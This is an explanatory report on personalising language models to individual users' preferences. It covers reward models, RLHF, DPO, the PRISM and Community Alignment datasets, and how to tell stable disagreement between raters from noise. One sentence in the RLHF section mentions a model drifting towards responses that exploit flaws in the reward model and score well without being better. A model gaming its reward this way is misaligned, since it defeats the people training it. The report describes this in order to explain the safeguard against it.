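# Personalising language models to individual preferences: telling taste from noise, and the effect on alignment

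## How language models learn preferences, and what it means to personalise them

Large language models, which power assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn how to respond partly from human judgements. Developers show people several responses to the same prompt, ask which is best, and train the model to produce more responses like the ones people chose. Developers usually pool the judgements of many people and give everyone the same model. Personalising a model means fitting its responses to one person.

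*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a problem with pooling preferences. A user types "I'm struggling with a loss." One response mentions the love and support of the person's faith. The other is a secular reminder that healing takes time. A religious user may well choose the first and a secular user the second, without either making a mistake.

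Whether a developer should do anything about this depends on three questions. The first is whether the difference lasts, since the secular user might have clicked in a hurry or might choose the other reply next week. The second is whether a model can learn the difference from the few choices that one person makes. The third is whether the model should act on what it learns, which is easy enough to answer for a message of condolence but much harder when the user prefers to be told they are right.

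A rater is someone whose judgements of responses supply the training or test data, and a user is someone the model serves. Raters and users are mostly different people.

### From choices to a trained model

Language models learn preferences from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response a rater chose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses a real example in which a participant asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the participant preferred that answer. That choice had little to do with taste, but the condolence example would take the same form in the data, with nothing to mark it as a different kind of question.

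From many such pairs developers train a reward model, which gives any response a score meant to predict what people prefer. They often build it by taking a pretrained language model, removing its final layer and attaching a part that outputs a single number. Nobody observes these rewards directly, so the training needs an assumption that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

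P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. If the secular reply has a reward of 2 and the religious reply a reward of 1, the formula predicts that raters will choose the secular reply 73% of the time. A difference of 3 gives 95%, and no difference gives 50%. Rewards of 12 and 11 also give 73%, because the prediction depends only on the difference. In statistical terms, the difference is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of this kind would reveal it, but the absolute level is not. Training then adjusts the reward function to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

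The formula depends on the responses but not on who is choosing between them. Using it means treating all raters as if they shared one underlying reward, and treating every departure from that reward as chance. A reward model or language model trained without distinguishing the raters is a pooled model.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train the language model. In the standard sequence, as Liu and colleagues describe it, developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good answers that people have written. They then collect preference pairs and train the reward model. In the last stage, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The algorithm maximises the expected reward minus a penalty,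 which is a constant times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's current output probabilities and those it started with. Without this penalty, the language model can drift towards responses that exploit flaws in the reward model and score well without being any better.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, does without a separate reward model. It compares the language model in training, π, with the model it started from, π₀, and treats the change in a response's probability as that response's reward:

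r(response) = β · log [ π(response | prompt) / π₀(response | prompt) ]

For each preference pair, DPO puts the gap between the two implied rewards into the same logistic formula as before and adjusts π to make the recorded choices more probable. The constant β controls how far the model can move from its starting point, like the penalty in RLHF. Standard DPO doesn't account for who made each choice either.

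### What the usual data leave out

The most obvious omission is the rater's identity. HH, a collection of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness that Anthropic released in 2022, contains 169,352 comparisons from 115 people, but according to Zhang and colleagues it does not separate the judgements by rater. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) lists limited information about raters, including missing identifiers, among the gaps in existing datasets. Without rater identities, researchers cannot tell whether conflicting judgements come from two people who always disagree or from one person who keeps changing their mind.

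A preference pair also can't record indifference, because one reply must be marked as the winner and the other as the loser. If a rater finds two condolence messages equally good and picks the one on the left, the recorded data are the same as if the other message would have upset them. Kirk and colleagues similarly object to the field's reliance on such either-or comparisons because they come without finer ratings or explanations.

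The data also lack repeat answers from the same rater, which may be the most serious gap for personalisation. If 100 raters each judge the condolence pair once and 73 choose the secular reply, it could be that every rater has a 0.73 probability of choosing it, or that 73 would always choose it and 27 never would. Both populations produce the same pooled data and the same reward model. In the first, the variation is noise, which reflects no lasting difference in what people prefer, and a model fitted to each rater's single answer would be fitting that noise. In the second, the variation is persistent disagreement, which remains when each person answers the same question again, and a pooled model that favours the secular reply fails the same 27 people every time.

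Asking each person the same question again would distinguish these populations. If the waverers' two answers are independent, about 61% of them (0.73² + 0.27²) will repeat their first choice, whereas everyone in the divided population will repeat theirs.

### Two places to put the user

A personalised model needs a term for the user, which Bradley–Terry lacks. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the reward as r(x, y, u), where x is the prompt, y the response and u the user. In practice, designers have to decide where in the system u goes.

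Information about the user, u, can go into the text that the model receives. The developer puts a user profile before the question, made up of instructions written by the user, details saved from earlier chats, or a summary of past behaviour. The model's parameters, the numbers set during training, stay the same for everybody. Alternatively, the developer can put u into the parameters by training a small set of numbers on one person's recorded choices. These numbers form a per-user term added to what all users share. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, call the text-based route explicit and the weight-based route implicit, because learned numbers can capture preferences that show in a person's choices but that the person never put into words. The method they test has some features of both. It learns a short sequence of artificial tokens for each user and places it before the prompt,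 where a written profile would go, but people can't read the sequence.

A profile works immediately, without further training, and the user can read and correct it. But Xie and colleagues note that a model's input length is limited and that a stored description gives a rather static picture of a person. The model also interprets the profile according to its pooled training, so two users who both write "be direct" get the same kind of directness even if they meant different things. Learned parameters could in principle capture that difference, but one person's interactions often provide too little feedback to learn from. Developers who take this route therefore tend to use data from other users with similar preferences as well.

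The major assistants of 2026 personalise their responses using text about the user. Kirk and colleagues report in *PRISM-X* that deployed systems typically insert this text into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and the developers' own accounts are consistent with this.

OpenAI's assistant has the longest list of sources. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, these can include past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how the memory system developed. In April 2024 ChatGPT could save notes during a conversation, mostly when given a strong cue such as a request to remember something. A year later OpenAI added a background process that draws on the chat history. The 2026 version continually rewrites the resulting memories, so a trip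 planned for July is recorded in August as one the user took.

Claude's memory is divided into topics that the user can open, edit or delete, and Claude can also search earlier conversations. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists subjects that this memory leaves out unless the user opts in, including health, politics and religious belief. By default, then, the memory omits religious belief, the one fact that would determine which condolence to send.

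According to Google's *Personal Intelligence*, Gemini considers a prompt alongside custom instructions, past chats and connected Google apps. Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, explains that Gemini 3 can take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words), but a user's emails and photos often exceed this by orders of magnitude, so Google's system has to select and condense this data. It can also misinterpret what it finds. In one of Venkatachary's examples, the model may infer from a receipt for heavy metal tickets that the user loves heavy metal, when the user bought them as a birthday present for a brother.

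None of the three companies describes training separate parameters for each user. Any training on users' conversations updates the shared model. OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information from personal accounts when the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on. Google trains on prompts and responses in Gemini, though not directly on a user's Gmail inbox or photo library. Some products for organisations do personalise a model's weights. The start-up Engram, for example, trains pretrained models on a customer's own information, according to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*.

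### PRISM and Community Alignment

To study individual preferences, researchers need data that record who made each judgement. Two public collections do this at a useful scale, and much of the evidence about personalisation uses them. The figures below, which include HH for comparison, come mostly from Zhang and colleagues.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
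| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Judgements linked to raters | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Form of the judgement | Choice between two | Score for each response | Choice among four |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |

Kirk and colleagues collected PRISM in November and December 2023 from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, recruited through the online platform Prolific. For Britain and the United States, they drew samples of 300 matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate national studies so that the countries with the most Prolific workers would not dominate. All the participants spoke English, and the sample is still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

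Each participant first filled in a survey that asked for demographic details, a description of their values, instructions for an ideal AI model, and how much qualities such as factual accuracy or creativity mattered to them. Participants then normally held six conversations with language models: two on anything they liked, two on something important to them, and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered each opening prompt. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the participant couldn't see. The highest-rated model continued the conversation, offering two responses at each further turn. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses, all linked to pseudonymous profiles. About 530 of the participants returned two years later to try models trained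 on these ratings.

The slider captures some information that a forced choice loses. Two nearly equal scores suggest indifference, and Kirk and colleagues used a tie threshold of five points when they ranked the 21 models. They acknowledge that scoring is harder than choosing, which adds noise within each person's answers, and that one person's 70 may not mean the same as another's. Participants also chose their own topics and wrote their own prompts, so a difference between two people's scores may come from the people, what they asked about or which models replied.

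Community Alignment, a dataset collected by Zhang and colleagues at Meta, makes such comparisons easier. Its raters live in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They chose among four responses to prompts that either they or the researchers had written. Many raters saw the same researcher-written prompts, so at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Conversations ran for two to four turns, and raters explained their choices in writing for 44% of the comparisons. The researchers used a training phase, attention tests and human checks of the written explanations to keep out careless answers.

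The design is most unusual in how the researchers generated the responses. Researchers usually draw each candidate independently from a model, so the candidates tend to be similar. If the model never generates the religious condolence, no rater can choose it. Zhang and colleagues tested this on everyday prompts. Averaged across models, only 15% of sets of four independent draws contained a response that leaned towards traditional values. When they told a single model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", the share rose to 60%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, and they used it to produce three of the four candidates for the opening turn of each conversation in Community Alignment. The fourth was an ordinary response from Meta's Llama model.

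The same paper also reports a survey of 15,000 people who were not among the dataset's raters. The polling company YouGov recruited them to represent the same five countries. Each person saw 20 prompts from a set of 60 and chose among four responses to each. One was an ordinary Llama response. The researchers had curated the other three, with two at opposite ends of a known dimension of values, such as secular versus traditional, and one balanced between them. Averaging a person's choices across prompts gave their position on each dimension.

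## When an answer expresses a preference

Personalising a model means treating a person's recorded choices as evidence of their preferences, but those choices are sometimes poor evidence. Suppose a rater clicks on a secular condolence message instead of a religious one. At least five things could explain the click.

The rater may have a stable preference. If so, they would favour the secular message again next week, and would still favour it if the two messages swapped places or the instructions were worded slightly differently.

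Or the rater may have constructed a preference on the spot. Someone who has never thought about condolences has to form a view while reading. They might choose the religious message because it strikes them as warmer, or reject it because it seems to presume too much. The judgement is sincere, but it could easily have gone the other way.

A rater with a non-attitude has no opinion about the messages and picks one because the task requires an answer.

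A slip or interface artefact means the record doesn't match what the rater thought. They may have clicked the wrong button, skipped one of the messages or misunderstood the rating scale.

Finally, the rater may have read the question differently from the person who wrote it. If the instructions ask which message is more helpful and the rater takes "helpful" to mean "comforting", the rater is sincerely answering a different question from the one intended.

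These explanations can overlap, since someone with a firm preference can still click the wrong button. They lead to different expectations about what happens when a researcher asks again:

| Behind the answer | Same question again | Question reworded or responses reordered |
|---|---|---|
| Stable preference | Usually the same answer | Usually the same answer |
| Constructed preference | The same answer if the same considerations come to mind | Often a different answer |
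| Non-attitude | Close to chance, unless a habit such as picking the left-hand response decides it | Close to chance, or whatever the habit dictates |
| Slip or artefact | A one-off mistake disappears, but a confusing interface misleads again | Depends on whether the change removes the cause |
| Different reading | Usually the same answer | The same answer until the wording rules out the rater's reading |

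The division largely follows a taxonomy by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They argue that AI researchers have spent years studying how to combine people's preferences but very little time asking whether the answers they collect are preferences at all. They extend this criticism to personalisation, because fitting a model to one rater assumes that the rater has stable preferences.

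### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Both ideas are much older than language models. The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964, after comparing the same people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the earlier answer barely predicted the later one, which suggested that many respondents had no opinion to report. Later survey research, which Ghafouri and colleagues summarise, suggests that such people answer anyway because they want to be cooperative or don't want to look ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option, which a standard preference pair lacks, can dramatically shift the distribution of survey answers.

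The classic evidence for constructed preference comes from gambling experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971. People often chose a bet with a good chance of a modest win over one with a small chance of a large win, but put a higher price on the bet they had turned down. No single ranking of the two bets can produce both answers. In a 1995 review, Slovic argued that people often build a ranking when asked, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind, rather than consulting a complete one they already have. Asking for a price, for instance, makes people think about the size of the prize. This matters for preference data because people give scores in PRISM and make choices in Community Alignment, and the same person might rank the same responses differently under the two methods.

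People are also bad at explaining how they made a choice. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and favoured the rightmost over the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and they described differences in the stockings instead.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found something similar with model responses. Fifty people recruited online chose the better of two responses, then explained their choice on a separate page. On four trials per person, that page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that called it their choice. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had picked an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which claims that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as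 specific and accurate.

This doesn't establish that the participants had no preference when they chose. They saw only one response on the explanation page, so they couldn't compare, and some of their explanations drew on the response they had actually picked. Wu also didn't ask anyone to choose again. The experiment does weaken the case for treating a written reason as proof of a settled preference. Community Alignment used raters' explanations to screen out careless answers, which seems sensible, but a careful rater can give a good explanation for a view they formed only moments earlier.

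### Some hard cases

A rater who consistently reads "helpful" as "comforting" will give the same answers to the same questions a month later, so a consistency test won't detect a problem. Whether there is one depends on what the developer wants to know. If the developer wants to find the most informative responses, this rater's answers measure how comforting the responses are instead, and pooling them with answers from raters who read "helpful" as "informative" averages two different qualities.

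If a rater wants comfort from an assistant, a personalised model that learns to provide it has learned correctly. But the rater may have judged by comfort only because they thought the instructions asked for it. A model fitted to those judgements would then offer reassurance when the person wanted accurate tax advice. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher could ask the rater separately which response is more comforting, which is more informative and which they would rather receive. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest interviewing raters about how they understood the criteria.

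Kirk and colleagues gave PRISM participants no guidelines on what makes a response good, so there was no intended reading to depart from. This suits a dataset about personal preferences, but it also means that two people with the same tastes can score responses on different qualities.

A forced choice makes it hard to tell considered indifference from a non-attitude, the absence of any opinion. Someone who reads two condolence messages carefully and decides that either would do has formed an opinion, but still has to pick one, as would a person with no opinion.

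Raters often declare a tie when they are allowed to. In an experiment in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers and could mark a pair as tied. The researchers excluded one person who agreed less with the others. In 63% of the disagreements among the remaining five, one person marked a tie and the other picked a side. When two people both picked a side, they agreed fairly well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.68 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). So when raters have to pick a side, much of what looks like conflicting taste may come from people who saw little difference between the answers.

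A constructed preference can also be repeatable. If the same feature always draws a rater's attention, such as the length of a response or its place on the screen, the rater will reach the same verdict each time. The stocking shoppers might well have chosen the rightmost pair again the next day. A retest therefore needs to repeat the comparison while changing things that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the responses.

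Two answers can also disagree without either being noise. A person may sincerely and firmly prefer the secular message in one session, then come to prefer the religious one after their mother dies. A short interval between tests makes such changes less likely, but it also makes people more likely to remember what they said.

### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of these problems in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked each of 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100, and deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts.

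Neither PluriHarms nor PRISM was designed to retest raters, so Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs (35.66%) were inconsistent, and the median rater was inconsistent on 36.7% of their own pairs. In PRISM, they report that 136 of 683 pairs (19.91%) were inconsistent, but that the median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs.

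The two PRISM figures could in principle both be true of the same pairs, though they look hard to reconcile. The overall rate counts every pair equally, while the median counts every rater equally. A few very consistent raters with many pairs could therefore lower the overall rate even if most raters, with only a handful of pairs each, were much less consistent.

A simpler explanation, supported by other numbers in the paper, is that the figures describe different sets of pairs. An appendix reports 43,933 pairs in PRISM at the same similarity threshold, of which 54.94% are inconsistent, close to the 56.4% median. The average gap between scores, 23.7 points, also fits this larger set better. If four-fifths of the gaps were below 15 points, the remaining fifth would have to average nearly 60 points or more to produce that figure, but the average was 35 in the inconsistent cases that Ghafouri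 and colleagues examined most closely.

The larger set probably consists mostly of different responses to the same prompt. Up to four models answered each opening message, so one participant could produce six pairs with an identical prompt. People with clear preferences would often give those responses very different scores. According to *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026), PRISM participants gave the responses they chose an average score of 81.7 and the others 54.1. If this explanation is right, the 56.4% figure largely reflects people liking one answer more than another, rather than the typical rater contradicting themselves more than half the time.

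Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 involved identical responses to identical prompts, and 44 of those also came from the same model, so even the 19.91% does not measure only repeated answers.

These 44 pairs are the study's closest equivalent to a person answering the same question twice. Ghafouri and colleagues classified them by hand as 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four measurement artefacts and one real but unsettled preference. In one non-attitude, a person rated the response "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In another, a person rated an accurate explanation of whether one can bury a geocache at 89 and 15. In a typical constructed preference, a person gave ratings of 87 and 54 to a neutral response about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The response could seem balanced or evasive, depending on which thought came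 first. The artefacts included a response that only repeated the user's message, which was rated 47 on one occasion and 1 on another.

The researchers selected all 44 cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points. The percentages are therefore shares of these inconsistent cases, and the 57% figure does not mean that 57% of all PRISM ratings are non-attitudes. To estimate how common each category is in PRISM, one would also need to know how many identical pairs received similar scores.

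The classification also depends heavily on judgement. Among other things, the researchers coded whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the exchange, and they used this to decide what counted as a non-attitude. All 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classed as non-attitudes, partly because of how the researchers defined the category.

The greeting's differing scores have other possible explanations. A rater might read the scale in two ways, giving the response 100 as a greeting and 10 as a piece of information. The researchers matched the prompt, the response and the model, but apparently not the earlier conversation, so a friendly "You're welcome!" might score badly after an unhelpful exchange. Some repeats may also have come from the same occasion. After the opening turn, PRISM participants compared two responses from the same model, and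 Kirk and colleagues note cases in which a participant rated identical responses to a single prompt. A person asked to choose between two copies of the same greeting might move the sliders apart just to continue the conversation.

The PluriHarms analysis tests whether people's scores change when a request is reworded, rather than when it is repeated. It uses only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of those pairs to be equivalent requests in different words. Across these three pairs, a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. The rate was 5% for a pair of harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, and 24.2% for a pair of requests for help in manipulating a nuclear reactor. One person rated the reactor prompt about overriding boron controls and ignoring alarms at 100, and the prompt about adjusting boron levels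 and suppressing automatic shutdown at 0.

Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a constructed preference, with the rater reacting to the surface wording. That may be right, but the second prompt also refers to maximising power output, which could sound like an ordinary engineering goal to someone who knows little about reactors. Raters as a group scored the second prompt 14.9 points lower. Some of them may have understood the two prompts as different requests, in which case their views about harm could have been quite stable.

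### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They measured inconsistency in yet another way. For each rater and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, they calculated how much the person's scores varied across prompts on that theme. They then divided this by the variation expected from the same number of that person's ratings drawn at random. A ratio well below 1 means that the person scores prompts on the same theme similarly.

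This ratio probably does not measure inconsistency in the ordinary sense. The prompts on a theme range from mild to severe, so a rater who gives the mild ones low scores and the severe ones high scores will have a higher ratio than one who gives them all high scores. The first rater may be paying closer attention to the details. Ghafouri and colleagues report that raters with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average, and they interpret this as a bias towards leniency among unreliable raters. It could equally reflect a difference between people who judge by topic and people who judge by the particular request.

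The flips come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and counted a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful". The majority changed on 17 prompts when the raters came only from the more consistent half instead of the whole group, and on 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Out of 150 prompts, 17 would be 11.3% and the two counts together would be 18.7%, so the headline figure seems to combine both comparisons. Removing the less consistent raters alone would flip about one prompt in nine. Most of the prompts are borderline by design, so a small shift is enough to change the majority on many of them.

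The result still matters to developers, because it means the choice of raters can change what a model learns to treat as harmful. It doesn't show that the remaining raters' judgements are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering in this way would improve a reward model.

### Asking the same person again

A direct retest avoids most of these difficulties, but few researchers have run one on judgements of model responses. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small one. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair used remembered information about the participant, and the other didn't. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

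They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They did so in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had originally called it "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better". Changing to "about the same" counted as a disagreement, so not every disagreement was a reversal.

The sample is too small to support precise conclusions. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere between about 57% and 78%, and the real uncertainty is greater because only ten people supplied all the answers. The difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance, although it is in the expected direction. However, the conditions should have favoured consistency, because the participants judged answers to their own questions and the researchers had picked pairs whose answers differed substantially. Raters comparing two similar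 answers to a stranger's question might well be less consistent. Because of this result, the researchers tested their reward model only on pairs with a "much better" verdict.

Larger retests exist for other kinds of judgement. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. One study had 30 participants and another had 82, with up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers repeatedly showed six of the pairs, varying the order of the patients and their characteristics to make the pairs harder to recognise.

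In the larger study, participants made their usual choice about 99% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 86–88% of the time on controversial pairs. This measure is more generous than the one in the three-day retest, because it compares each answer with the person's usual one and so can't fall below 50%. Given the reported spread between participants, the 86–88% figure corresponds to roughly 80% agreement between any two of a person's answers to the same controversial pair.

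The kidney study also offers some evidence about slips. After each choice, a message told participants which patient was about to get the kidney and let them go back, which they did in fewer than 2% of trials. Some people no doubt clicked through without reading, but mistakes that people notice at once seem too rare to account for changes of 12–14% on the controversial pairs. Choices were less stable when participants found the decision harder and took longer over it, which fits constructed or weak preferences better than carelessness.

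How people read may give a similar clue. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded raters' reading behaviour and found that repeated movement back and forth between two responses was associated with disagreement between raters, while rereading in general was associated with agreement. Collecting these signals costs less than running a second session, but they come from disagreements between people and haven't yet been tied to whether one person would change their mind.

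In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) report human inconsistency of 14.5% on easy pairs and 33.2% on hard ones when the order of the answers is reversed. But they gave the two orders to different people, so the figures include ordinary differences of opinion and are not true retest results. For changes over a much longer period, the best source is PRISM-X, whose participants returned after two years.

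Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers repeat 5–8% of the items in ordinary data collection, which would add little to the cost. To judge an individual rater's consistency, however, they recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items. The median PRISM rater made only 19 comparisons, so this check could double the work for someone whose preferences a personalised model is meant to learn.

### Treating inconsistency as a weak preference

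The main reply to these objections is that preference models already allow for inconsistency. In a random-utility model, the value a person places on a response has a fixed part and a part that varies between occasions, and the person chooses the response with the higher total at the time. With a standard assumption about the varying part, this gives the Bradley–Terry formula. Under that formula, a person who chooses the secular message 75% of the time has a weak preference for it, equal to a reward difference of about 1.1.

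This is a good answer for weak but stable preferences. It also works for many constructed preferences, as Ghafouri and colleagues accept. If different considerations come to mind on different days, and the person chooses the secular message on three days out of four, a model that favours it will please them more often than one that doesn't. This holds only if the occasions in the data resemble those on which the person will use the model. If the 75% arises because the person chooses the secular message every time under one wording of the instructions and half the time under another, it reflects the researcher's mix of wordings as much as the person's preference.

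Non-attitudes, answers people give without having a preference, are harder to model. If people guess at random, they choose each response 50% of the time and the reward difference is zero, which does little harm when there is plenty of data. But with only one answer per question, a model fitted to an individual can mistake guesses for tastes. If the person tends to pick the longer response when guessing, the model will learn a preference for length that they may not have.

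Random slips make preferences look weaker than they are. Someone who always means to choose the secular message but misclicks 5% of the time will select it 95% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that implies a reward difference of about 3, however strongly the person feels. A model can include a separate error rate to correct for this. Fixing systematic artefacts, such as a slider that many people read backwards, requires a better interface.

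The reply doesn't address raters who read the question differently. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" may choose the comforting response every time, which leaves no inconsistency for the random part to account for. The model will estimate that person's taste for comfort accurately but treat it as their view of what is helpful. Repeating the question won't reveal the mistake, but asking about comfort and usefulness separately might.

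## Telling lasting disagreement from noise

Standard preference data can't show whether a disagreement between raters is noise or a lasting difference, no matter how many comparisons a developer collects. Asking some people the same question twice can show how much of the disagreement is lasting. Letting people answer that they have no preference also helps.

### What data can and can't identify

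Sometimes there is too little data to answer a question. If seven out of ten raters choose the secular condolence message, the true share in the population they came from could easily be half or almost nine-tenths. Asking another thousand raters would give a precise estimate. At other times, two explanations predict exactly the same data, so collecting more can't show which is right.

Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in the New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics entry *identification*, define a quantity as identifiable if it has the same value in all observationally equivalent explanations. Two explanations are observationally equivalent if they give the same probabilities to everything the researcher could observe. In the Bradley–Terry model, differences between rewards are identifiable in this sense, but their absolute level is not.

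Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026) explain in *Identifying Behavioral Types* that a quantity is identifiable if it follows from the exact distribution of the observable data. Identifiability therefore concerns an ideal case in which the researcher knows that distribution. In practice, the researcher still has to estimate an identifiable quantity from a limited sample, but if the quantity isn't identifiable, no method of estimation can be relied on to approach the right value as the sample grows. Identifiability also depends on the kind of data, so a quantity that isn't identifiable from one questionnaire may be identifiable from another.

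### Three quantities behind one percentage

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) applies this idea to disagreement between raters. Its model considers one pair of responses, A and B, at a time. Each time a person considers the pair, they prefer A, prefer B or have no preference, and each person has their own stable probabilities for the three outcomes. "No preference" covers ties, refusals, indecision and pairs the person finds impossible to compare.

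A person's lean, m, is their probability of preferring A minus their probability of preferring B. Someone who prefers A 70% of the time, prefers B 10% of the time and otherwise has no preference leans 0.6 towards A. The model describes a whole population with three numbers:

- The average direction, μ, is the average of everyone's lean. It runs from −1 (everyone always prefers B) to +1 (everyone always prefers A).
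- Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of the leans, or how far people's leans typically are from the average, squared. It is 0 if everyone has the same lean, however noisy their answers, and reaches its maximum of 1 if half the people always prefer A and half always prefer B.
- The no-preference share, α, is the average probability of having no preference.

In a forced choice, people with no preference still have to pick, and the model assumes they pick A or B with equal probability. The share of answers that favour A is then (1 + μ) / 2. If 73% of raters choose the secular message, μ is 0.46. Nothing else about the population affects the share, so anonymous forced choices identify μ but not τ or α, unless the raters are unanimous.

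The choices do set some limits on the other two quantities. A person who has no preference 40% of the time can lean at most 0.6 in either direction. Averaged over the population, this gives α ≤ 1 − |μ|. The square of a lean can't exceed its size either, so the average squared lean is at most 1 − α. Subtracting μ² turns the average squared lean into the variance, which gives the limit on persistent disagreement:

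τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

Saravanan and colleagues prove that every combination within these limits is possible. If 73% choose the secular message, α could be anything from 0 to 0.54, and τ anything from 0 to about 0.79. At one extreme, 73% of people always prefer the secular message and 27% always prefer the religious one. At another, 46% always prefer the secular message and 54% never have a preference, but half of those 54% happen to pick the religious message. Nobody in that population prefers the religious message, although it received 27% of the recorded choices.

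The uncertainty about τ is greatest when raters split evenly and smaller when the result is lopsided. If 95% of raters choose A, for example, τ can't be above 0.19.

### Three populations behind a 50/50 split

Saravanan and colleagues describe three very different populations in which exactly half of the raters would choose A. In the first row of the table, every rater has a preference each time they look, but it is equally likely to go either way.

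| Population | Share choosing A | Same answer when asked twice | Share who abstain if they can | τ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Two settled camps | 50% | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0 | 1 |

If people fall into two camps, personalising the model could please everyone. If everyone's answers change from one time to the next, fitting a model to each person's answer would only reproduce noise. If everyone is indifferent, either response will do, though the developer may want to check why nobody had a view.

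No analysis of anonymous forced choices can reliably tell camps from waverers, because both populations produce data with the same distribution. A statistical test that returns either "camps" or "waverers" will therefore return "camps" equally often for both. If it does so 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time when there are camps and 90% of the time when there aren't. The two error rates always add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more, regardless of the number of comparisons.

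### Asking the same person twice

Repeating a question separates the settled camps from the other two populations, and it also measures persistent disagreement exactly in mixed cases. If A is scored as +1 and B as −1, a person's answers average out to their lean, m, because random guesses average zero.

Now ask each person twice, and assume that any chance variation in the second answer is independent of the first. For two independent answers from one person, the average of the product is the product of the averages, m × m. Across the population, the product therefore averages E[m²], the mean squared lean. The covariance of the two answers is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

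Cov(first answer, second answer) = E[m²] − μ² = Var(m) = τ

A chance departure from someone's usual answer on one occasion doesn't predict their answer on the next, so the noise drops out and only the lasting differences between people remain.

The same result has a form that doesn't need the +1 and −1 coding. The product of two answers is +1 when they match and −1 when they differ, so the probability that they differ is half of one minus the average product. For two answers from the same person, that is (1 − μ² − τ) / 2. For answers from two different people, chosen at random, it is (1 − μ²) / 2. Subtracting one from the other leaves τ / 2:

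τ = 2 × (disagreement between different people − disagreement of people with themselves)

If people disagree with each other no more than they disagree with themselves, there is no persistent disagreement.

### What a retest rate of 68% means

Test–retest agreement alone doesn't measure persistent disagreement. For example, two populations can have the same test–retest agreement even though people persistently disagree only in the second. In the first, everyone chooses A with probability 0.8. In the second, half the people choose A with probability 0.8 and the other half choose B with probability 0.8.

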